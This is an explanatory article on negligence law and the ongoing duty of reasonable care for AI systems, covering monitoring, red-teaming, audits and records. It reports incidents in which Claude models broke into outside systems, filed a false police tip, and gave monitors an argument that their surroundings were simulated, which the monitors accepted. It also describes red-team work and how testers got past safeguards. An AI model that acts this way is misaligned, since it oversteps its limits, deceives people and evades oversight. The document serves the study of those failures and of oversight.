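# Monitoring, auditing, documentation and red-teaming as part of reasonable care for AI systems

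## What is reasonable care, and why does it continue after an AI system is released?

Reasonable care is the level of precaution that a sensible person or company would take in the circumstances. Someone who takes less, and injures another person as a result, commits the civil wrong of negligence and may have to pay compensation. The duty to take reasonable care covers nearly every risky activity by default, from driving a car to running a hospital, so it applied to companies that build or use artificial intelligence before any legislature wrote a rule for them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that developers of the most capable AI systems owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract.

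For an AI system, much of this care consists of monitoring the system in use, red-teaming it (deliberately trying to make it fail), auditing it and keeping records. Some of this work happens before release, but much of it can only happen afterwards, when real users, new data and later updates expose faults that earlier tests missed. The law described here is mainly that of the American states, where judges develop negligence law case by case. Courts in Britain and Canada apply closely related principles.

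### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence has four elements. The defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury is of a kind for which courts award damages. According to *Negligent Torts*, a chapter of an H2O online law casebook, the person suing (the plaintiff) must prove these by the greater weight of the evidence, which means showing that they are more likely than not to be true.

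Duty is seldom hard to establish, because modern courts define it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Breach is harder to establish, and monitoring, testing and records bear most directly on it. The standard of care is objective. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, though nobody would have to adopt cutting-edge research that the field has barely tried. Industry custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive.

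To prove causation, the plaintiff must first show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. When a fully autonomous car drives into a barrier, few people will doubt that the driving caused the crash, but the developer may still argue that an extra safety measure would have made no difference. This is the natural defence to a complaint about missing monitoring, and the plaintiff must then show that somebody watching would have noticed the fault and could have acted in time. The injury must also be a reasonably foreseeable result of the conduct (proximate cause). Choi gives little weight to the argument that a model's own unpredictable behaviour breaks the chain of causation, because the developer need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm. The argument is stronger where a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

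Negligence requires harm, which usually means bodily injury or damage to property. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence. Lost money or emotional distress alone often doesn't qualify, which leaves a gap for AI. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions because its developer was careless and defrauds a customer. Under existing doctrine, the customer would probably have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to such cases.

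### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a court does not ask whether the defendant breached a duty of care. If rubble from a neighbour's dynamite hits you, or a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour must compensate you however careful he was. Weil gives these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* and argues that the law should treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) the same way.

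Courts may decline to hold AI developers strictly liable. In deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, they consider how large its risks are, how far care can reduce them, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are slow to add activities to this category and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. Products liability, which is partly strict, might also apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan concludes that, for now, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

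Whether AI developers should be strictly liable is disputed. Strict liability spares victims the expense of finding out what went on inside a company. It also pushes the party that knows most about a risk to act on that knowledge, although Choi notes that this advantage disappears if developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a sensible cost. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability could deprive people of useful systems. A chatbot that helps doctors reason about diagnoses will sometimes suggest a plausible but wrong answer, and a patient may die. A developer that had to pay for every such death, but collected only part of the value of the correct answers, might withdraw the function.

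Another argument concerns harms too large for anyone to pay for. Ramakrishnan supposes a developer worth $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and lowers the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, an advanced regime costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. Because the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, moving from the basic to the advanced regime under strict liability would cost it $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected payments. A purely self-interested firm would keep the basic regime. Under negligence, the same move could save it $50 million in expected payments, because a firm that a court finds careful pays nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. On these figures the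 incentive is too weak, because the regime costs more than all the expected liability it could remove, even though it would avert $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced regime.

The liability rule also determines how useful the four practices are in court. Under strict liability, monitoring helps a company only by preventing accidents. Under negligence, it can also help after an accident, as evidence that the company was careful.

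### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges moored outside her. Men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines while moving other boats. The lines gave way, and all six barges drifted until a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her owner's attendant, the bargee, had left 21 hours before she broke loose.

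In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke away and sank shared the blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and that the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

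The same considerations appear in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The passage reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty* lists the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions as the "primary factors". Simons (2001) notes in *The Hand Formula in the Draft "Restatement (Third) of Torts"* that other considerations may supplement or partly displace these factors, for instance in an emergency or when the person at fault is a child.

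A precaution rarely removes a risk completely, so its cost should be compared with how much it reduces the expected loss, as *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* explains. In a hypothetical case, monitoring an AI system would cost a company $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million harm from 5% to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $400,000 a year.

- Expected loss without monitoring: 5% × $10 million = $500,000 a year
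- Expected loss with monitoring: 1% × $10 million = $100,000 a year
- Loss averted: $400,000 a year, for a burden of $200,000

Going without the monitoring is unreasonable. A second programme at the same price that only halved the remaining risk would avert $50,000 a year, so the formula would not require it.

In this example, about $100,000 a year of expected loss remains, and the victims bear it if the company has been careful. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* proposes keeping Hand's test where the victim dealt with the injurer voluntarily, but dividing the loss according to causal responsibility where the victim was an outsider.

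A more immediate difficulty is that the 5% and the 1% are made up. In the example, the answer changes if monitoring cuts the yearly risk by less than two percentage points, and nobody may know a new AI system's risk that precisely. Hand could draw on decisions about unattended vessels going back to 1843, but a developer may have only a few months of experience with a model. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot list them, let alone assign a probability to each. People may also draw new abilities out of it after release by training it on a little more data or building software around it.

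Choi quotes the American government's risk-management framework for AI on the "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review. A low failure rate in the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to P. L can vary widely, because the same model might give one patient bad advice or help an attacker to disable a power grid.

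So the formula seldom yields a number that a court could rely on, but it identifies the issues the two sides need to argue about. It also makes measuring the risk part of taking precautions, since a company that never measures how often its system fails has no good basis for saying that the risk was small.

### Four practices and three actors

Monitoring is continuing observation of a system in use to detect errors, misuse and change. Alongside monitoring, post-deployment validation retests the system after release to check whether it performs as claimed on the people and tasks it now serves. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its faults. An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Documentation is the written record of how people built and tested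 the system, what limits they knew of, and what they did when something went wrong.

Different organisations do this work. A developer trains an AI model or system, or substantially modifies one. A deployer uses the model or system in its own work or service. Either may be the operator, meaning whoever is running the system. A third-party auditor examines a model or system that it neither developed nor deployed.

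Suppose a hospital buys a tool that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Before the sale, the developer's red team tests it on blurred images and X-rays of patients with pacemakers, and the developer records which scanners and patient groups its tests covered. After the sale, the developer collects fault reports from customers and issues corrections. The hospital, as deployer, tries the tool on its own past X-rays before any doctor relies on it. After that, it tracks how often radiologists overrule the tool and repeats the trial on past X-rays whenever the developer sends an update. An outside auditor might check the developer's accuracy claim on images the developer has never seen and report whether it holds.

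One organisation can have two of these roles. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that takes a copy of a general-purpose model and trains it further to diagnose rare diseases. The university is then a developer as well as a possible deployer, and it may properly be liable if it does the training carelessly and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis.

### Why release does not end the matter

The owner of the *Anna C* was not excused by the fact that the bargee had tied the barge up properly before he left. Hand held that proper mooring is not always a sufficient answer, because the danger depends on the weather and on what other people are doing in the harbour. A developer that points to the tests its model passed before release makes much the same argument as the barge owner.

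Conditions change for an AI system too. The hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to treat an older population than the one in the developer's data, and the tool's error rate can rise even though nobody has changed the tool. Users of a general-purpose model make requests that its developer never tried. Van der Merwe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a user, some months after release, tells a model to make money, and the model breaks into bank accounts. Ramakrishnan notes that the protections a developer has trained into a model may weaken even within one long conversation.

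The system also changes after release. Teams continually manage and service many AI products, which is one reason Choi doubts that "product" is the right word for them. An update that corrects one fault can introduce another, and a test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

Other faults exist before release but are too rare for testing to find. If the X-ray tool fails badly on one image in 10,000, a test on 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A perfect score on that test would rule out only failure rates above roughly three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If hospitals then use the tool on a million images a year, they should expect about 100 of these failures each year. Only someone monitoring the tool in use is likely to see the pattern.

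NIST, the American standards agency, similarly calls monitoring after deployment a crucial practice because AI systems vary and behave unpredictably. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Rismani and colleagues, which found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices revealed dangers in machine-learning systems but needed continuous monitoring after deployment to remain workable. Such monitoring still has gaps, barriers and open questions, which are the subject of a NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026).

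It is less certain how far courts will turn this advice into a legal duty. Choi expects a negligence inquiry to cover deployment and maintenance as well as design and testing. Sellers of ordinary products can already have a duty to warn about dangers discovered after sale, and some statutes now impose duties on AI companies directly. But courts have issued few judgments about general-purpose models. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the American Law Institute's project to draw principles for such cases from existing tort law, began only after the institute's council approved it in October 2024.

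Whether a company took reasonable care after release will depend largely on what it could still have done. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, change its behaviour and suspend accounts. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who takes his own life with the help of information from a model, where readily available monitoring would have picked up strong signs of his distress. Ramakrishnan argues that the law should not rule out liability in such a case, even if courts set a high bar for these claims. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download can no longer monitor or correct the copies that other people run. It therefore has to take any precautions against faults in those copies before publication, including deciding whether to publish at all.

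## What should an operator monitor and test again after release?

An operator that still controls its system after release can monitor it in a repeating cycle. The operator measures how well the system works at the start, logs what it does, has people review a sample of the outputs, and compares those outputs with what happened afterwards. When errors exceed a limit it set in advance, the operator corrects or restricts the system or restores an earlier version, then tells the people affected and tests again.

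Monitoring after release is difficult because a small rise in errors can take thousands of reviewed cases to detect, and a search for rare harms usually flags far more harmless cases than harmful ones.

### The baseline and the logs

A baseline is a measurement of how the system performs on the operator's own cases before anyone relies on it. The hospital can get one from its trial of the pneumonia tool on past X-rays, if it uses several thousand images, counts missed cases and false alarms separately, and breaks the results down by scanner and patient group. Without a baseline, a hospital that finds a 3% error rate in the second year cannot tell whether the tool has got worse.

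Accuracy is only one of the things to measure. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. For the hospital, how people interact with the tool matters nearly as much as its accuracy. Radiologists may grow used to the tool and stop checking its answers, even if it reads X-rays as well as ever. Such human factors made up a larger share of the issues raised in the workshops than of those in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected them.

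A log should let somebody reconstruct what happened in a single case. For the X-ray tool, it should include the image, the answer, the time, the model version and whether the radiologist accepted the answer. If the hospital leaves out the version, nobody can connect a run of errors with an update. For an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as filling in forms or running code, the log should also include those actions. Even good logs can miss some uses of AI. Rao and colleagues note that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, which an employer's monitoring does not cover.

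### Reviewing outputs and comparing them with outcomes

Complaints reveal serious failures, but an operator cannot calculate an error rate from them because many people never notice an error or never report it. Reviewers therefore also need a random sample. In the hospital, a second radiologist might read 100 randomly chosen X-rays a week without seeing the tool's answers, which could influence the reading. A language model can review far more cases than people can, but somebody has to check its judgements against those of human reviewers.

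Later outcomes are often better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, but they can take months to arrive, and the system may have influenced them. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never falls seriously ill, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version on past records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. They compared each patient's scores with whether the patient developed sepsis.

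- Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%.
- At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%.
- It flagged 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709 (67%).
- About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis.

Epic's sepsis model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Only 183 of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had not already received timely antibiotics, so it would have given doctors useful information in few cases. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. If so, Epic's figures were weak evidence of how the model would perform in a hospital that had not tuned it, and each hospital needed its own baseline.

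The model's behaviour also changed when its patient population changed. In a later study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% when Covid-19 arrived. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2021) that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

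These figures describe an older version of the model. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that Epic overhauled it in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Neither the Michigan results nor Epic's earlier ones can be assumed to apply to the new version.

Later studies of the original model reached different conclusions. Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined about 77,000 Michigan hospital stays and found that the model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time before they met the criteria for sepsis. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from data that doctors generated after they suspected sepsis.

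Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in Ohio. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours when the alerts went to doctors and pharmacists, compared with 3.0 hours without them. Even a weak predictor may help if staff respond well to it, so a hospital should track patient outcomes as well as the accuracy of the scores.

### How many cases it takes to notice a change

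Suppose the X-ray tool's error rate rises from 2% to 3%. On a million images a year, that means 10,000 more errors. The hospital compares a sample from before the change with an equally large sample from after it. It wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula gives the number of cases for each period:

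(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the two error counts vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the change the hospital wants to detect. On average, reviewers would find 76 errors in the first 3,800 cases and 114 in the second. At 100 cases a week, each period would take about nine months.

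Larger changes are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 cases in each period, and detecting a rise to 10% takes about 140. If the hospital had a baseline large enough to establish the original rate almost exactly, it would need only about 1,750 new cases to detect the rise to 3%.

An average across all patients can hide a problem in one group. If that group makes up a tenth of patients, a random sample needs about 38,000 X-rays to include 3,800 from that group, so the hospital would do better to sample the group separately.

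Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms. A team that tested fresh data every week at the 5% significance level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if the tool never changed. Statistical methods for continuous checking keep this risk under control, and factories have used them for decades.

These numbers affect what an injured patient can prove. If the hospital reviewed 100 cases a week and the error rate rose to 3%, the reviews would probably not have revealed the rise by the time a patient was injured two months later. The patient would have to show that reasonable care required more reviews, or that some other sign should have alerted the hospital. For the most serious errors, an operator should not wait for statistics, because one missed collapsed lung may be reason enough to investigate.

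### Searching for rare harms

Random samples are of little use for finding rare harms, so operators also run automatic detectors over everything the system does. If 100 of an operator's million conversations are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- Harmful conversations: 100, of which the detector catches 90
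- Harmless conversations: 999,900, of which it flags about 10,000
- Chance that a flagged conversation is harmful: 90 in about 10,090, or 0.9%

If each review took three minutes, reviewers would spend about 500 hours on the flagged conversations to find the 90 harmful ones. If the operator instead suspended every flagged account automatically, it would punish about 110 innocent users for each harmful conversation it caught, assuming one conversation per user. Raising the catch rate to 100% would find only ten more harmful conversations, while cutting the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false alarms.

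A second detector can check what the first one flags. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would leave 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones. But two detectors built on similar models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. The company, which develops the Claude models, first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

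Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. The result is reassuring only to the extent that Claude reliably recognises such incidents in transcripts. Anthropic could run the wider search only because it had kept the records.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

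Another incident at Anthropic went undetected for ten weeks. Late on July 18, 2026, the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form and falsely claimed to have seen someone who matched a description near a street named on the page.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic took 72 days to discover the model's false tip (on September 28) and another nine to tell the police (on October 7). Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

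Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, while the Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". The two judgements are compatible. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and that it had never reached a detective. Anthropic's monitoring played no part in this. If the tip had reached a detective, the ten-week delay would have been long enough for someone to waste time on it or question the wrong person.

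The developer was using the model internally in this case, so customer privacy did not prevent it from monitoring that use. With an automatic alert whenever the model submitted a form to an outside website, someone might have noticed the case within a day. Anthropic later took the broader precaution of cutting off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. It also began modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely.

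The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another incident in which detection took longer than containment. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get access to Anthropic models for work outside their assignments. The access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

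### Responding and telling people

Finding a fault helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that it was often unclear what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly. An operator can write down in advance which findings call for action, who decides, and who can switch the system off at night or on a weekend.

Correcting a model may take weeks, so the first response is usually to restrict it. The hospital could stop using the X-ray tool on images from the new scanner but keep using it on images from the other scanners. An operator can also quickly go back to an earlier version if it has kept that version in working order. OpenAI did this in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

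When a system acts on its own, even a quick human response may come too late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of control suits an internal test, where interrupting a task by mistake does little harm, but a mistaken interruption of a hospital's system could injure someone.

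The operator then has to tell the people affected, who may be able to limit the damage. A hospital that finds the X-ray tool has been missing pneumonia should have doctors recheck the earlier images and contact patients who may need treatment. It should also tell the developer, because the tool may have the same fault at other hospitals. Some statutes now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but a patient with untreated pneumonia may need to hear sooner.

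### When to test again

Monitoring may show that something has gone wrong, but some events call for new tests before anything does.

| Event | Why earlier results may no longer apply | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A model update | A correction in one place can cause errors in another | The old and new versions on the same cases |
| A new tool or permission | The system can do things that nobody has tried | Its actions as well as its answers |
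| A new population or setting | The new cases may differ from those in the baseline | A fresh sample from the new group |
| A reported harm | Similar failures may have gone unnoticed | Past logs for similar cases, then the corrected system |

The Philadelphia tip illustrates the second row. A model that only writes text can produce a false witness statement, but one that can also submit forms can send it to the police. An operator that gives a model this ability needs to test what the model sends and to whom, even if the model has not changed.

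Testing the old and new versions of a model on the same cases takes fewer cases than testing each version on a separate sample, because the difficulty of the cases is the same for both. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should also run each case several times.

A deployer that uses a model over the internet may not know when the developer updates it, because the developer can do so without touching anything on the deployer's premises. Participants in the NIST workshops also said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. One safeguard is to run the same few hundred test cases every week and investigate any sudden change in the answers. Periodic tests on recent cases are also worthwhile, because the mix of patients or users can change gradually, without an event that would prompt a review.

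In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers should announce significant changes in advance and give reasons that users can understand. Lange cites research on an AI companion app whose developer changed the companion's behaviour without telling users. The share of posts about mental health in the app's online community then rose roughly fivefold. Such posts don't establish that their writers were ill, and the most upset users may have posted most, but the developer could have watched for such a rise and reconsidered the update.

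### Guidance from NIST and the FDA

NIST's voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks calls for a monitoring plan that covers user feedback, incident response, and ways to override and retire the system. Organisations set their own sample sizes and error limits. The agency's 2026 report by Rao and colleagues also sets no requirements. It lists problems including a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, uncertainty about which commercial monitoring tools work, and incident databases that each use their own criteria. Some of the researchers it cites expect any standard written today to be out of date within a few years.

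As a result, a court would find little agreement on how much monitoring of a general-purpose model is customary. That makes it harder for an injured person to show that the operator broke a norm, and equally hard for the operator to show that it did what the field accepts as sufficient.

Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell an AI medical device. The plan sets out the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks each may bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may still need one.

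In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device. The draft recommends a plan for detecting changes in performance, deploying corrections and informing users. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers. In September 2025 the agency asked the public which measures, data sources and triggers for action work in practice, so it did not regard those questions as settled.

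### Harms visible only across many users

Some harms are hard to recognise in a single conversation. A user prone to delusions may spend weeks with a chatbot that agrees with each new belief, and every reply may look friendly when read alone. Lange argues that developers have a duty to look for such patterns because they, unlike an individual user, can see data from many users over many months.

The argument rests on fiduciary duty, the strict obligation that trustees and company directors owe to people whose interests they control. In Lange's view, a developer takes on a similar obligation when it builds an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites the user to rely on it over time. A fiduciary's duty of care includes finding out what they need to know to make competent decisions. A developer that could detect a pattern of harm but does not look for it therefore breaches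 that duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm.

Lange proposes monitoring whole groups of users, setting alert limits that catch gradual drift as well as sudden failures, writing down what staff will do when they find a pattern, and having outsiders review those decisions. The outsiders should also examine any claim that monitoring would be too expensive. They would need to see the developer's cost estimates, have no commercial ties to the developer, and be free to publish what they find.

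Whether developers are fiduciaries is contested. Critics of an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries objected that the companies' interests conflict too deeply with those of their users. Lange responds by limiting the argument to assistants that people come to rely on over long periods.

Negligence law would give users less than Lange's account does, because it requires a preventable harm, but Lange's argument is still relevant to negligence. If only the developer can see how often long conversations end badly, a developer that never looked would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

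A link in aggregate data between heavy chatbot use and distress does not prove that the chatbot caused the distress, because people in distress may turn to it more often. A developer can get better evidence by releasing an update to a randomly chosen group of users first and comparing them with everyone else. That would also limit how many people a bad update reaches.

Deliberate misuse can also become clearer across many conversations. A request to find a software flaw may be ordinary security work, but similar requests from linked accounts, targeting one company after another, may be part of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The company chose the most notable cases, so they show that monitoring finds some misuse,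 but not what share it finds.

### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers, and monitoring may expose this to strangers. In the detector example, reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless conversations for every million. Stored logs can also leak. Removing names does not always protect users, because the times and details of what they did may identify them. In the Hand formula, this loss of privacy is part of the burden of monitoring, but it falls on users, so a company that counts only its own burden will leave it out.

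An operator can study summaries of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Clio, a tool that Anthropic researchers described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones. Analysts see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. Its designers acknowledge that more privacy means less detail. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, scattered over many subjects, those conversations may never form a group large enough to appear.

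Other companies keep detailed monitoring in-house and restrict who can see the data. This protects users from outsiders but not from the company, and it makes the company's conclusions harder for others to check. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues add that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent a company from sharing its logs even when it wants to.

Lange accepts that a duty to monitor gives developers more power over users, and that a system designed to protect privacy can legitimately limit what developers must know. But a developer that chose such a design to avoid discovering harm would be evading its duty. Outsiders can judge a developer's reasons only if it recorded them at the time. Lange does not settle how far encryption, data minimisation or users' consent should limit the duty.

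A company that encrypts conversations so that it cannot read them can still run warning checks on users' devices, test the model on long simulated conversations before each update, and make it easy for users to report harm. The company can't be sure how much these measures would catch, so it would have more reason to be cautious about what it releases.

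## How much red-teaming is enough?

How much testing reasonable care requires depends on how bad the harm could be, how many people will use the system and whether anyone is likely to attack it. No fixed number of tests is enough. A red team can prove that a system has a fault by triggering it once, but even after thousands of failed attacks, the system may still have faults that nobody thought to look for.

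Monitoring catches faults only once a system is in use, so the first round of red-teaming should come before release, with further rounds when the system changes.

### How an exercise runs

Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot that answers patients' questions, looks up their records and books appointments. The red team starts by listing the harms it fears, such as the chatbot showing one patient another's test results or telling someone with chest pain to wait until Monday. Without such a list, testers tend to focus on whatever is easiest to provoke, such as rude language.

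The hospital then chooses the testers and decides how much access to give them. A tester with an ordinary patient's account learns what a stranger could do. One who can also read the chatbot's instructions and switch off its filters can tell whether the model gave a good answer or a filter caught a bad one. Both should work on a copy of the system that contains only invented patient records.

The testers attack the chatbot and record every attempt, including those that fail. Somebody then has to grade the results, which is easy for a leaked record but takes a clinician for some medical advice. Teams with thousands of results often use a second model as the grader, but it also makes mistakes. For example, when Anthropic ran new monitors over the records of its 2026 security incidents, they missed the most serious case. The model's written reasoning included an argument that its surroundings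 were simulated, and the monitors treated that argument as correct.

Testers usually summarise an exercise as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system fail. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that this rate may differ between sessions and recommends repeating the test to get a rough benchmark. The rate also depends on whether the attacks suit the system. A bank's chatbot could resist a thousand questions about chemistry and still reveal a customer's balance.

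After the developer fixes a fault, repeating the attack once is rarely enough to test the fix. If an attack works one time in five, a single retest has an 80% chance of failing to trigger the fault even if the fix did nothing. The testers need 14 clean retests to bring the chance of missing the fault every time below 5%. They should also try variations, because a hasty fix may block one wording and leave the weakness in place.

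Finally, the hospital adds the successful attacks to a set of tests that it runs before every update. These tests help catch old faults that return, but they become less informative about new ones as developers train their models to pass them, so people still need to look for new attacks.

### What different testers find

In-house teams know the system best and can start months before anyone else sees it, but they share the developer's blind spots. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show how severe the behaviour in its 2026 incidents would be. The company had never run a security exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has since added one.

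Hired specialists bring skills and test environments that the developer lacks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), outside partners offer more diverse scenarios than the company could build alone. But when several developers hire the same firm, a single mistake can affect all of them, as happened in 2026 to customers of Irregular, which builds and runs security tests for AI models.

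Government institutes can combine security expertise with access that developers don't give the public. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American and British government testers met OpenAI's staff roughly weekly and worked in cycles of probing, strengthening and retesting. OpenAI reported that the American team found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. The team's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

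The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how long its experts take to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. Testers found a general way past each model's safeguards against biological misuse, in about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second.

Automated testing has the widest coverage and is easy to repeat after each update, but it is poor at detecting harms it wasn't designed to look for. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which automatically generated tests exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed lists did, and a Chinese-language test that uncovered weaknesses English tests had missed. They also cite a review of red-teaming on 100 AI products, which concluded that automation widens coverage but human judgement remains indispensable.

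Public competitions and bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for the faults they find, bring in far more people and ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents and caused more than 60,000 violations of the agents' rules. These schemes find many ways to break a system but give a poor estimate of its ordinary error rate, because the participants are trying to win prizes.

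*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic used three of these approaches on one safeguard, a set of filters against questions about dangerous weapons.

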